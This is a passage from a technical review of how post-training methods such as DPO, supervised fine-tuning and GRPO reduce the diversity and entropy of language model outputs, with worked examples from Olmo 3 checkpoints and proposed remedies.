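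The fast recovery suggests that the earlier training made this knowledge hard to use but did not erase it. However, the matching questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, so the models may partly have learned how to handle that kind of prompt. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial chat models learn from many kinds of examples, so the experiment does not measure how much steerability commercial models have lost.

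Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the reinforcement learning objective for moving away from a target mix of viewpoints. In theory, every viewpoint in the target then keeps some probability, however weak the KL penalty becomes. In two preliminary tests, they rewarded one value in a pair and set a target mix for a second pair. The models learned the rewarded value, and their views on the second pair moved closer to the target.

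### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was noticeably worse after post-training.

The majority effect is one possible reason. Suppose that, for each of 100 questions, 60% of raters prefer the same answer. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives that answer a probability of 98%, even if it is correct for only 60 of the questions.

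Slocum and colleagues more recently compared DPO and Soft Preference Learning on standard multiple-choice tests. The models trained with the extra entropy weight were less overconfident and better calibrated. This supports the idea that the objective contributes to overconfidence, although the models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment.

Developers can correct much of this overconfidence on multiple-choice questions without retraining, because the answer is a single token. In the example above, a temperature of 10 would turn 98% back into 60%. The same temperature would ruin a paragraph, because the model would often choose very unlikely words.

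### Variety among good answers

Shypula and colleagues measured variety only among valid outputs, because nonsense can also be varied. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs as different if they returned different results on any test input.

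The researchers compared base models from the Llama and Tülu families with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. Without adjustment for quality, preference tuning reduced the variety of the programs' wording and structure. After adjustment, the tuned models produced more varied programs than the base models, and those trained with reinforcement learning produced more varied programs than those with supervised fine-tuning alone.

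Preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs overall because they wrote many more valid programs. Among valid programs, they produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Suppose one model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, while another writes 28, of which 14 are different. The second gives the user more distinct valid programs, although half of its valid programs are repeats.

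Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. The tuned model is better for someone who wants a few usable answers, but the less accurate, more varied model may eventually produce more distinct answers if someone can take thousands of samples and discard the bad ones. The experiment used only 32 programs per task, too few to show how many samples that would take, and Shypula and colleagues recommend testing larger samples.

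The pairwise measure also treats a valid program and a broken one as different, so a model that writes the same valid program 16 times and 16 broken ones scores 0.52 out of 1, while one that writes the valid program 32 times scores zero. A higher score therefore does not always mean more variety among valid programs.

The results for creative writing are less certain because there is no automatic test for a good story. Shypula and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts. For each pair of stories, they multiplied the two quality scores by one minus the similarity. Preference tuning lowered diversity when the measure ignored quality, but raised it when the measure included quality.

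The conclusion can depend on how harshly the judge scores weak writing. Suppose two stories by a tuned model have a quality of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.7, which gives a score of 0.24. Two stories by the base model with a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.13 if each had a quality of 0.4, but 0.29 if each had a quality of 0.6. A judge that gives higher scores to the polished style of chat models could therefore reverse the ranking.

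*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) offers another reason why the loss of diversity may be smaller than it looks. The paper found that tuned models give longer answers, which combine information that a base model spreads over several answers. If a base model names one cause of inflation per answer and a chat model lists five, the chat model's answers are more alike, but each reader learns more. This explanation applies better to requests for information than to requests for a single metaphor or joke, because a metaphor or joke usually contains only one idea.

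Developers can also reward variety directly, as long as they check quality too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method in which one model answers each prompt under six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers.

Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. However, the 40 shades came from prompts with different role numbers, so that count doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary when the input is the same. Its average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points after the training.

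## Olmo 3, followed through each stage of post-training

Most of the studies above compare a model before and after one kind of training, so they cannot show how the effects of several stages add up. For its Olmo 3 family, the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) from every stage, which lets researchers trace these effects. Karouzos and colleagues used these releases to find out at which stage the model's answers lose variety and whether the data or the training method is responsible. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values.

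### Three lines of training from one base model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were built. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million example answers with reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Some prompts appeared up to 16 times with different answers. The DPO stage used 200,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model about 50 times smaller, with no person judging the pairs. Reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. Most rewards came from automatic checks, and another language model scored the answers to general chat prompts.

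The Instruct models answer directly. Their training starts from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, not the base model. It continues with about 2.2 million examples that contain no reasoning and come from a wider range of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow, with partly different data.

The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO. The six versions differ in their rewards (mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, or a general mix) and in how long they trained.

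### Where each line loses variety

The mean pairwise distance between embeddings averaged 0.32 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring the distances, so the figures describe only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's distance each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
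|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think's loss of variety happens almost entirely in fine-tuning, as one would expect if cross-entropy reproduces the narrow range of answers from two source models. Instruct's loss is spread more evenly across the stages. Some benchmarks differ from these averages. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions such as word limits, and on WildBench, a set of real user requests, Instruct had lost more than Think by the end of fine-tuning.

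The −38% figure for Instruct is also misleading because it compares the checkpoint with the base model. Instruct inherited Think's 62% loss, and its own fine-tuning restored 24 percentage points. This rise in spread after fine-tuning on different examples is the study's best evidence that data matter. Correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also became more varied, with their mean distance rising from 0.060 to 0.098.

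Reinforcement learning slightly increased the spread of Think's answers and reduced that of Instruct's. As a share of the base model's spread on GSM8K, DPO restored 21% to Instruct, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty let Think recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But Instruct was also trained without a KL penalty, so this cannot explain why the spread rose in one model and fell in the other. The two models' prompts also differed, and Ettinger and colleagues list 104,869 for Think and 171,950 for Instruct.

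RL-Zero keeps most of its variety, but it also improves very little on many tests, and a model that has hardly changed will be about as varied as before. Its six versions solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. One version, trained for longer on programming, is more informative. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its answers were still slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 compared with 0.41). However, the base model solved 24% of MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, so its very low HumanEval score may have had more to do with formatting than with ability.

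The answers' wording often became more varied even as their meaning converged. For stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which estimates how many of the 16 stories were effectively different, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A language model judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so users would get better but more similar stories.

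### Suppressing the written reasoning

Think's answers might be similar because different chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, or because training concentrated probability on fewer answers regardless of the reasoning. To separate these explanations, Karouzos and colleagues kept the model's weights (its learned parameters) the same but inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that it answered immediately. If the written reasoning caused the narrowing, removing it should have restored the variety.

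For most tasks, the narrowing persisted when the same weights produced answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, the mean distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, far below the base model's 0.172. Over the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final Think model kept an average of 39% of the base model's distance with reasoning and 38% without. Accuracy fell without reasoning, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval.

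Summarisation is an exception. Suppressing reasoning doubled the distance for summaries of Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and raised it from 0.091 to 0.220 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The paper's statement that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity is therefore too strong. Some of the recovered variety was probably poor writing, because the judge preferred 50% of the news summaries to the reference summary, down from 98%.

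Embedding distance may also have missed some changes on mathematics problems, because solutions that differ only in their numbers can have almost the same embedding. A separate model for detecting contradictions between answers found more of them on GSM8K once the reasoning was removed, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a wider variety of wrong answers.

The test is limited because the Think models do not normally answer after an empty reasoning section, and because the study did not measure how varied their reasoning was. The test also does not show which part of the training put the narrowing in the weights.

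### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

To separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean distance between answers on six tasks with automatic checks, first for all answers and then for correct ones only. On GSM8K, the mean distance was lower in the final Instruct model than in the base model by 0.094 for all answers and by 0.061 for correct ones. By this measure, about 65% of the drop on GSM8K is true narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

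The shares in the paper's text do not always match its published averages. The table compares them with the same calculation for the final Instruct model.

| Test | True narrowing, as reported | True narrowing, calculated for Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57–64% | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 57–64% | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 57–64% | 60% |
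| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | 10% |

The largest discrepancy is for MBPP, where removed errors account for 38% of Instruct's loss according to the averages, so the text may have swapped the two parts. Program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, with the average structural distance among correct programs at 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval the three figures were much closer, at 0.59, 0.59 and 0.53.

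The low share for HumanEval is uncertain for another reason. The base model found a correct program within 16 attempts for only 14% of the 164 problems. Its figure for correct answers therefore comes from at most 23 problems, while the tuned models' figures cover nearly all 164. If the base model solved mainly simple problems with few possible solutions, the comparison understates how much variety training removed.

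Even where true narrowing accounts for most of the loss, it can be small. The base model's correct answers on GSM8K were equivalent to only 1.7 distinct answers, compared with 1.3 for Think. Correct solutions to an easy problem are similar whichever model writes them.

### What the narrowing costs in repeated sampling

Majority voting is a common way to improve accuracy without further training. A model answers the same question several times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the model's response. The table shows the effect on GSM8K.

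| Model | One attempt | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.0% | 80.4% |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | 50–61% | 75–84% |
| Instruct | 80% | 88% |
| Think | 93.0% | 93.4% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think has little to gain from voting because its answers are nearly identical. However, every model found the correct answer at least once for 94–97% of the problems, so Think could have gained only a few points even with perfect selection. A single attempt by Think is also more accurate than a vote over 16 attempts by the base model, so losing variety does little practical harm on this test.

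Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids part of this problem. On algebra, the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics and the Think model without reasoning both solved about 49% of problems in one attempt. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, which the paper presents as the reason for the larger gain.

This explanation is incomplete, because a vote counts only final answers, so two correct solutions count the same whether or not they use the same method. Voting depends more on whether a model's mistakes differ. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some problem. The right answer will usually win if the wrong answers are scattered over many values, but it will usually lose if they are all the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model.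 The base model's accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, so voting can lower accuracy even without post-training.

Pass@16, which assumes that someone can pick out a correct answer, shows the cost of narrowing more clearly.

| Test | Think, one attempt | Think, pass@16 | Instruct, one attempt | Instruct, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88% | 96% | 81% | 98% |
| MATH, algebra | 77% | 79% | 71% | 81% |
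| MATH, geometry | 51% | 60% | 43% | 63% |
| MBPP | 44% | 58% | 38% | 53% |

Think solves more problems than Instruct on all four tests with one attempt per problem, but Instruct solves more on three of them with 16 attempts. Someone who can check answers automatically might therefore prefer Instruct.

### Are the data responsible?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of diversity. Their comparison is observational because they studied existing models instead of changing one dataset at a time. Think and Instruct differ in how many models supplied their examples, in their prompts, in their starting points and in whether the examples contain reasoning. Any of these differences could affect when variety disappears. To test the number of source models directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts,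 using answers from two models for one copy and from ten for another.

The two lines end at similar levels, 38% and 34%, which also complicates the conclusion. In their discussion, Karouzos and colleagues make the narrower claim that data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but not the level at which it settles. They suggest that raising this level would require a different algorithm. That is possible, but the two lines also share data. Instruct inherits Think's fine-tuning, and the DPO stages draw on the same pool of prompts, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off for Instruct. The similar endpoints could come from this overlap as well as from the shared method.

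A smaller concern is that all models used a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Using 0.6 for every model therefore makes the losses look slightly smaller than they would at each model's recommended settings.

### Evidence from related experiments

Changing the data while keeping the method gives stronger evidence. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) did this for DPO with a procedure they call REDIPO. They sampled answers from a base model and its tuned version, and had the tuned version rewrite the base model's answers. After filtering for safety and quality, they built preference pairs that favoured answers unlike the others, as long as both answers in a pair followed the instructions about equally well. Compared with the original tuned models, the number of distinct answers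 on the NoveltyBench test rose by 33% for Olmo 3 7B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 134% for Qwen3-4B. DPO can evidently increase variety if the preferred answers are chosen for it, but this does not show that ordinary preference data caused all of the original loss.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues also attribute mode collapse during supervised fine-tuning to the data. They report that fine-tuning pulls models towards low-entropy examples and away from the wider variety of the pretraining text, and that the effect is stronger in larger models. To counter this, they propose labelling the pretraining documents by meaning and preserving the distribution of these labels during fine-tuning.

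Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Narrative Flattening*, a study of the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. They gave four checkpoints from the Instruct line the openings of human-written stories and sampled five continuations of each. The variance among continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and to 37–43% after DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO removed a large share, as it did on average for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. But on creative writing specifically, the smaller model lost 49% in fine-tuning and only 9% in DPO. The two studies agree more closely on the final result than on which stage caused it, and they used different prompts and measures.

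Li and colleagues also compared the models with people, which is useful because story writing has no automatic test for errors. Across continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the base model's writing style had about six times the variance of the human originals. Fine-tuning lowered this to 0.84 times the human level, and DPO lowered it to about half. Much of the variety lost at first may therefore have been excess, but training also reduced variance below the human level. Li and colleagues say their design cannot identify which data or rewards caused the change.

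Training methods designed to preserve diversity may score well on embedding measures and still produce similar stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that story openings and the development of emotional tone both became less varied even when models were trained with these methods.

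## Entropy loss in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

In the Olmo 3 models, most of the loss of variety happened before reinforcement learning. But when researchers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using mathematics or programming problems with automatic checks, the model's average token entropy often falls close to zero early in training, which they call entropy collapse. One cause is that the standard algorithms most strongly reinforce answers that are already common. But some of the lost entropy is only uncertainty among wrong answers.

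### How policy gradients and GRPO work

An automatic check marks an answer right or wrong but does not show how to improve it. Policy gradient methods therefore change how often the model gives each answer. The model samples an answer y, the check assigns it a reward, and the optimiser moves the parameters in the direction that raises log π(y), in proportion to the reward.

If every reward is positive, every sampled answer gets a push upwards, including the poor ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for that problem. The difference is the advantage, A, which is positive for answers that are better than usual. The average update is then

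E[A(y) ∇ log π(y)]

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which log π(y) rises fastest.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates the advantage by sampling several answers to the same problem and comparing their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if only one step was wrong. If all eight answers are correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The related method RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

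Generating answers is slow, so GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch. The policy changes during these updates, so the batch becomes less representative of its current output. GRPO therefore clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It typically stops raising a token's probability once this ratio exceeds 1.2 and stops lowering it once the ratio is below 0.8.

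### How entropy and accuracy change together

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

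They found that one formula with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relationship between accuracy R and token entropy H in each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Suppose accuracy is 20% when the entropy is 0.5 and 40% when it is 0.2. Then a is 0.47 and b is 0.97, and the formula predicts an accuracy of about 50% at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues tested such predictions on the Qwen2.5 models by fitting the constants to the first 36 steps. Over the next 200 steps, the typical error was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference to the curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

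Cui and colleagues interpret the formula as a trade of entropy for reward, with reward reaching a ceiling of b − a when no entropy is left. But a good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the improvement or that running out of it stops further gains. Removing wrong answers both raises accuracy and lowers entropy, so the two would move together even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues found no clear relationship between the level of entropy and accuracy when they changed entropy deliberately, and they note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

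### Why entropy falls

The softmax function turns a language model's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities: πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Raising one logit by a small amount δ raises that option's log-probability by (1 − πᵢ)δ and lowers all the others by πᵢδ. Putting these changes into the formula for entropy and adding up the effects of all the logits gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ πᵢ (log πᵢ + H) Δzᵢ

The average of log π is −H, so the term in brackets is an option's log-probability minus the average. The sum is therefore the covariance of log π and Δz, as in the formula from the first section.

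The next step is to find how training changes the logits. If each option has a reward rᵢ, the expected reward is J = Σ πᵢrᵢ, and its slope with respect to zᵢ is πᵢ(rᵢ − J), or πᵢAᵢ. With a learning rate of η, one step of the exact gradient changes each logit by ηπᵢAᵢ, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

Suppose a model chooses X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If only X earns a point, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and the logits change by 0.16η and −0.16η. The entropy falls by about 0.071η. If only Y earns a point, the signs reverse and the entropy rises by the same amount. It keeps rising until it peaks at 0.69, when the two options are equally likely, and then falls towards zero as the probability of Y approaches 1.

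Entropy therefore falls from the start if the answers a model already prefers tend to be correct. Cui and colleagues found this in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, where the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was larger for easier problems, where the model's preferences were more reliable.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, extend the analysis to penalties. Rewarding a common token or penalising a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalising a common one raises it. Most sampled tokens are common, so rewards should mostly lower entropy and penalties mostly raise it. In their experiments with GRPO, entropy collapsed quickly when the model learned only from correct answers and stayed high when it learned only from wrong ones.

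Hao and colleagues also dispute the accuracy of the covariance estimate used by Cui and colleagues. Across three models, that estimate had a correlation of between about 0 and 0.05 with the actual change in token entropy, while their own had a correlation of 0.39–0.42. Yet Yu and colleagues found that covariance predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 comparisons between successive checkpoints, and its size with a median error of 12.7%.

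These results are compatible because the researchers calculated covariance differently. Yu and colleagues compared every token in the vocabulary with the alternatives at the same position, as the formula requires, and used the measured changes in the logits. For their practical estimate, Cui and colleagues compared each sampled token with the batch average, which mixes easy and hard positions. The formula itself therefore remains well supported.

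### Why common correct answers grow faster

The factor πᵢ in the update favours answers that are already likely. Suppose a problem has two correct answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and one wrong answer with a probability of 0.4. Both correct answers earn one point and have an advantage of 0.4, but their logits rise by 0.20η and 0.04η respectively. The first logit rises five times as much because the model samples that answer five times as often, and each sample raises the logit.

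The natural gradient method removes this effect by measuring the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. In this example, the update changes each logit by ηAᵢ. The logits of both correct answers rise by 0.4η, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at 5 to 1. The table compares the two methods at the same error rates.

| Wrong answers left | Correct answers, ordinary gradient | Correct answers, natural gradient |
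|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 50% and 10% | 50% and 10% |
| 10% | 82% and 8% | 75% and 15% |
| 1% | 96% and 3% | 82.5% and 16.5% |
| 0.1% | 99% and 1% | 83% and 17% |

Under the natural gradient, the total entropy still falls from 0.94 to 0.45, but only because the errors disappear. Under the ordinary gradient, the second answer becomes rarer although it is always correct. This happens even without sampling noise, unlike the random drift described in the first section. The natural gradient is rarely used for language models because it takes much more computation.

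*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule for the ordinary gradient. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

The paper concludes that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, even with equal rewards. In the example, the second answer would disappear if training never ended. But the paper also describes the ratio's growth as exponential, which does not follow, because the advantages shrink as errors become rare. The growth rate falls from 0.16 at the start to about 0.009 when 1% of answers are wrong. Training usually ends long before the collapse is complete. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which speeds up the later stages.

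The paper also claims that its rule holds with or without a KL penalty. This is true only of the part of the update that comes from the reward, because a KL penalty pulls equally rewarded answers back towards the reference model's proportions. The example is also simpler than a real language model, where answers share parameters, so making one correct answer more likely can make a similar one more likely too.

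### Dividing rewards by how common an answer is

The same paper's remedy is inverse probability scaling. In the example, it changes the first correct answer's logit by 0, the second's by 0.8η and the wrong answer's by −0.8η. Training continues until the two correct answers each have half the probability.

The method estimates the probabilities from the group of answers that GRPO already samples. Suppose five of eight answers are A, one is B and two are wrong. The method divides the reward of 1 for each A by 5/8, giving 1.6, and the reward of 1 for B by 1/8, giving 8. The five As then have a total reward of 8, the same as the single B.

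In one test, a program moves step by step across a grid and earns a reward based on where it stops. The two-dimensional grid has four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version found all four. The scaled version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for ordinary GRPO. In four dimensions the difference was smaller, 0.00037 compared with 0.00052.

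This method is harder to apply to mathematics because it requires a way to tell when two answers are the same outcome. Two proofs rarely match word for word. If each of eight texts counts as a separate outcome, all the rewards are multiplied by eight, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. If only the final answer counts, all correct solutions are the same outcome, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of reaching that answer.

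### Limiting the updates that reduce entropy

A more traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy rise out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model was no more accurate than with the alternatives. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

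They then looked for the tokens responsible for the drop in entropy. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. One of their methods, Clip-Cov, randomly selects 0.02% of all tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of each update. The other, KL-Cov, adds a KL penalty to the top 0.2% of tokens by covariance for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

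Cui and colleagues compared these methods with the asymmetric clipping in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The higher limit mainly helps rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the old limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it because its probability would have to exceed 1. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

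| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with asymmetric clipping | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it remained more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The largest gains came on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model improved by about 15 percentage points. Each set has only 30 problems, although the researchers averaged the results over 32 attempts.

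The benefits were less consistent when Yu and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. KL-Cov raised the larger model's average accuracy from 31.7% to 35.7% but lowered the smaller model's from 24.4% to 23.4%. Clip-Cov did best on the smaller model, but when the larger one was trained with it, accuracy on one test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as answers grew to the maximum length and stopped giving a final result in the required format. Each method was run only once, so it is unclear how often this failure would happen.

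Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, examined why asymmetric clipping works. They found that the upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have reduced it. Hao and colleagues found that loosening the upper limit slowed or reversed entropy collapse, while loosening the lower limit made it worse.

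But entropy can collapse without clipping. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO that made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clipping limits never applied. Its entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps, following almost the same path as ordinary GRPO's.

Their own method, which doesn't use clipping, estimates how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy. It then rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it so that their total effects balance. For example, if the reductions add up to 3 and the increases to 1, it multiplies the reductions by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5, so both total 1.5. They report more stable entropy and better results than the other methods on six mathematics tests.

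### Apple's methods and the effect of numerical precision

Researchers at Apple propose adjusting the strength of the remedy during training. In REPO, a method from Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, each token's advantage becomes

A − β (log π − average log π)

The correction slightly raises the advantage of rare tokens and lowers that of common ones. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, the advantage of X (probability 0.8) falls by 0.03 and that of Y (0.2) rises by 0.11. The tested version also makes the correction proportional to the size of the advantage. The program doubles the correction's strength when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. A second method, ADAPO, adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32 in a similar way.

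Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, in which a model completes tasks in simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, with one update per batch, lost considerably less. This differs from Xu and colleagues' result, possibly because the models and tasks were different. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO.

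The researchers also took models trained on one of the two tasks and trained them further on the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO did better. Low entropy at the end of training may therefore matter more if a developer plans further training. Across all runs, models that kept more entropy during training tended to be more accurate, especially on AppWorld. This is a correlation, and the methods also differed in other ways.

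Some entropy loss may come from rounding. Training software often stores numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. For a token with a probability of 1%, rounding the old and new log-probabilities can shift the ratio of the new probability to the old by up to 3%. Errors of +0.03 and −0.03 in the logarithm multiply the ratio by 1.0305 and 0.9704, which average more than 1. Rounding therefore makes ratios slightly too high on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of DAPO's asymmetry.

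Petrenko and colleagues calculated the ratios at full precision and switched training to float16, a more precise 16-bit format. On AppWorld, the entropy of Qwen3-8B under DAPO then rose quickly instead of collapsing. They conclude that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have been numerical artefacts. However, the average bias in this example is less than 0.1%, which seems too small to explain such a large change. Switching to float16 also reduced differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, which may have mattered more. Rounding the ratio also cannot explain the collapse that Xu and colleagues found with one update per batch.

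### Which uncertainty disappears

These remedies all aim to preserve token entropy, but models with more entropy do not always perform better. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Another of the six, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller model trained with GTPO still solved 61.0% of the MATH500 problems and the larger one 71.0%, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on the smaller model, although its final entropy was among the lowest.

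One reason is that much of the entropy comes from failed attempts. For each trained model, Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong attempts at the same 40 to 57 questions. Token entropy was higher in the wrong attempts in all 12 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of them. A method that preserves entropy could therefore mainly preserve uncertainty in wrong solutions. The comparison covers only questions that a model often got right and often got wrong, so it may not hold for very easy or very hard problems.

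To measure useful variety more directly, they sorted the correct solutions by their main mathematical strategy. They counted only solutions that another model judged validly reasoned, and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after training. Every method reduced this number, but not by much. The smaller model kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of its effective number of strategies, and the larger one between 85.9% and 96.2%. The lowest figure in each range came from GTPO, which preserved most of the variety despite its near-zero entropy.

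As in the earlier example of the 100-token proof, a model can have near-zero token entropy and still use different strategies. The results therefore suggest that correct solutions became moderately less varied, but much less so than the fall in token entropy would imply. Since Yu and colleagues ran each method once on models from a single family, small differences between methods are uncertain.

### Image generators with constant entropy

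Image generators show the opposite problem, in which diversity falls but policy entropy doesn't. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied models that turn random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the network calculates an average next state, and the program adds random noise with a preset standard deviation σ. For an image with d numerical values, the entropy of one step is

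(d/2) log(2πeσ²)

where π is the usual constant, 3.14. Nothing in this formula depends on the network, so training cannot change the entropy.

The images can still become more alike even if the entropy of a step doesn't change. Suppose the starting value x has a standard deviation of 1, and one step multiplies it by c and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If c = 1, the results have a standard deviation of about 1.005. If training reduces c to 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, and every starting value leads to almost the same result.

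Tan and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.dev with a version of GRPO. The reward was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. They then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and compared them using DINO, a separate image-recognition network. "Perceptual entropy" in the table is a measure they propose and add to the reward. It estimates how much the noise at each step changes the features that an image-recognition network detects.

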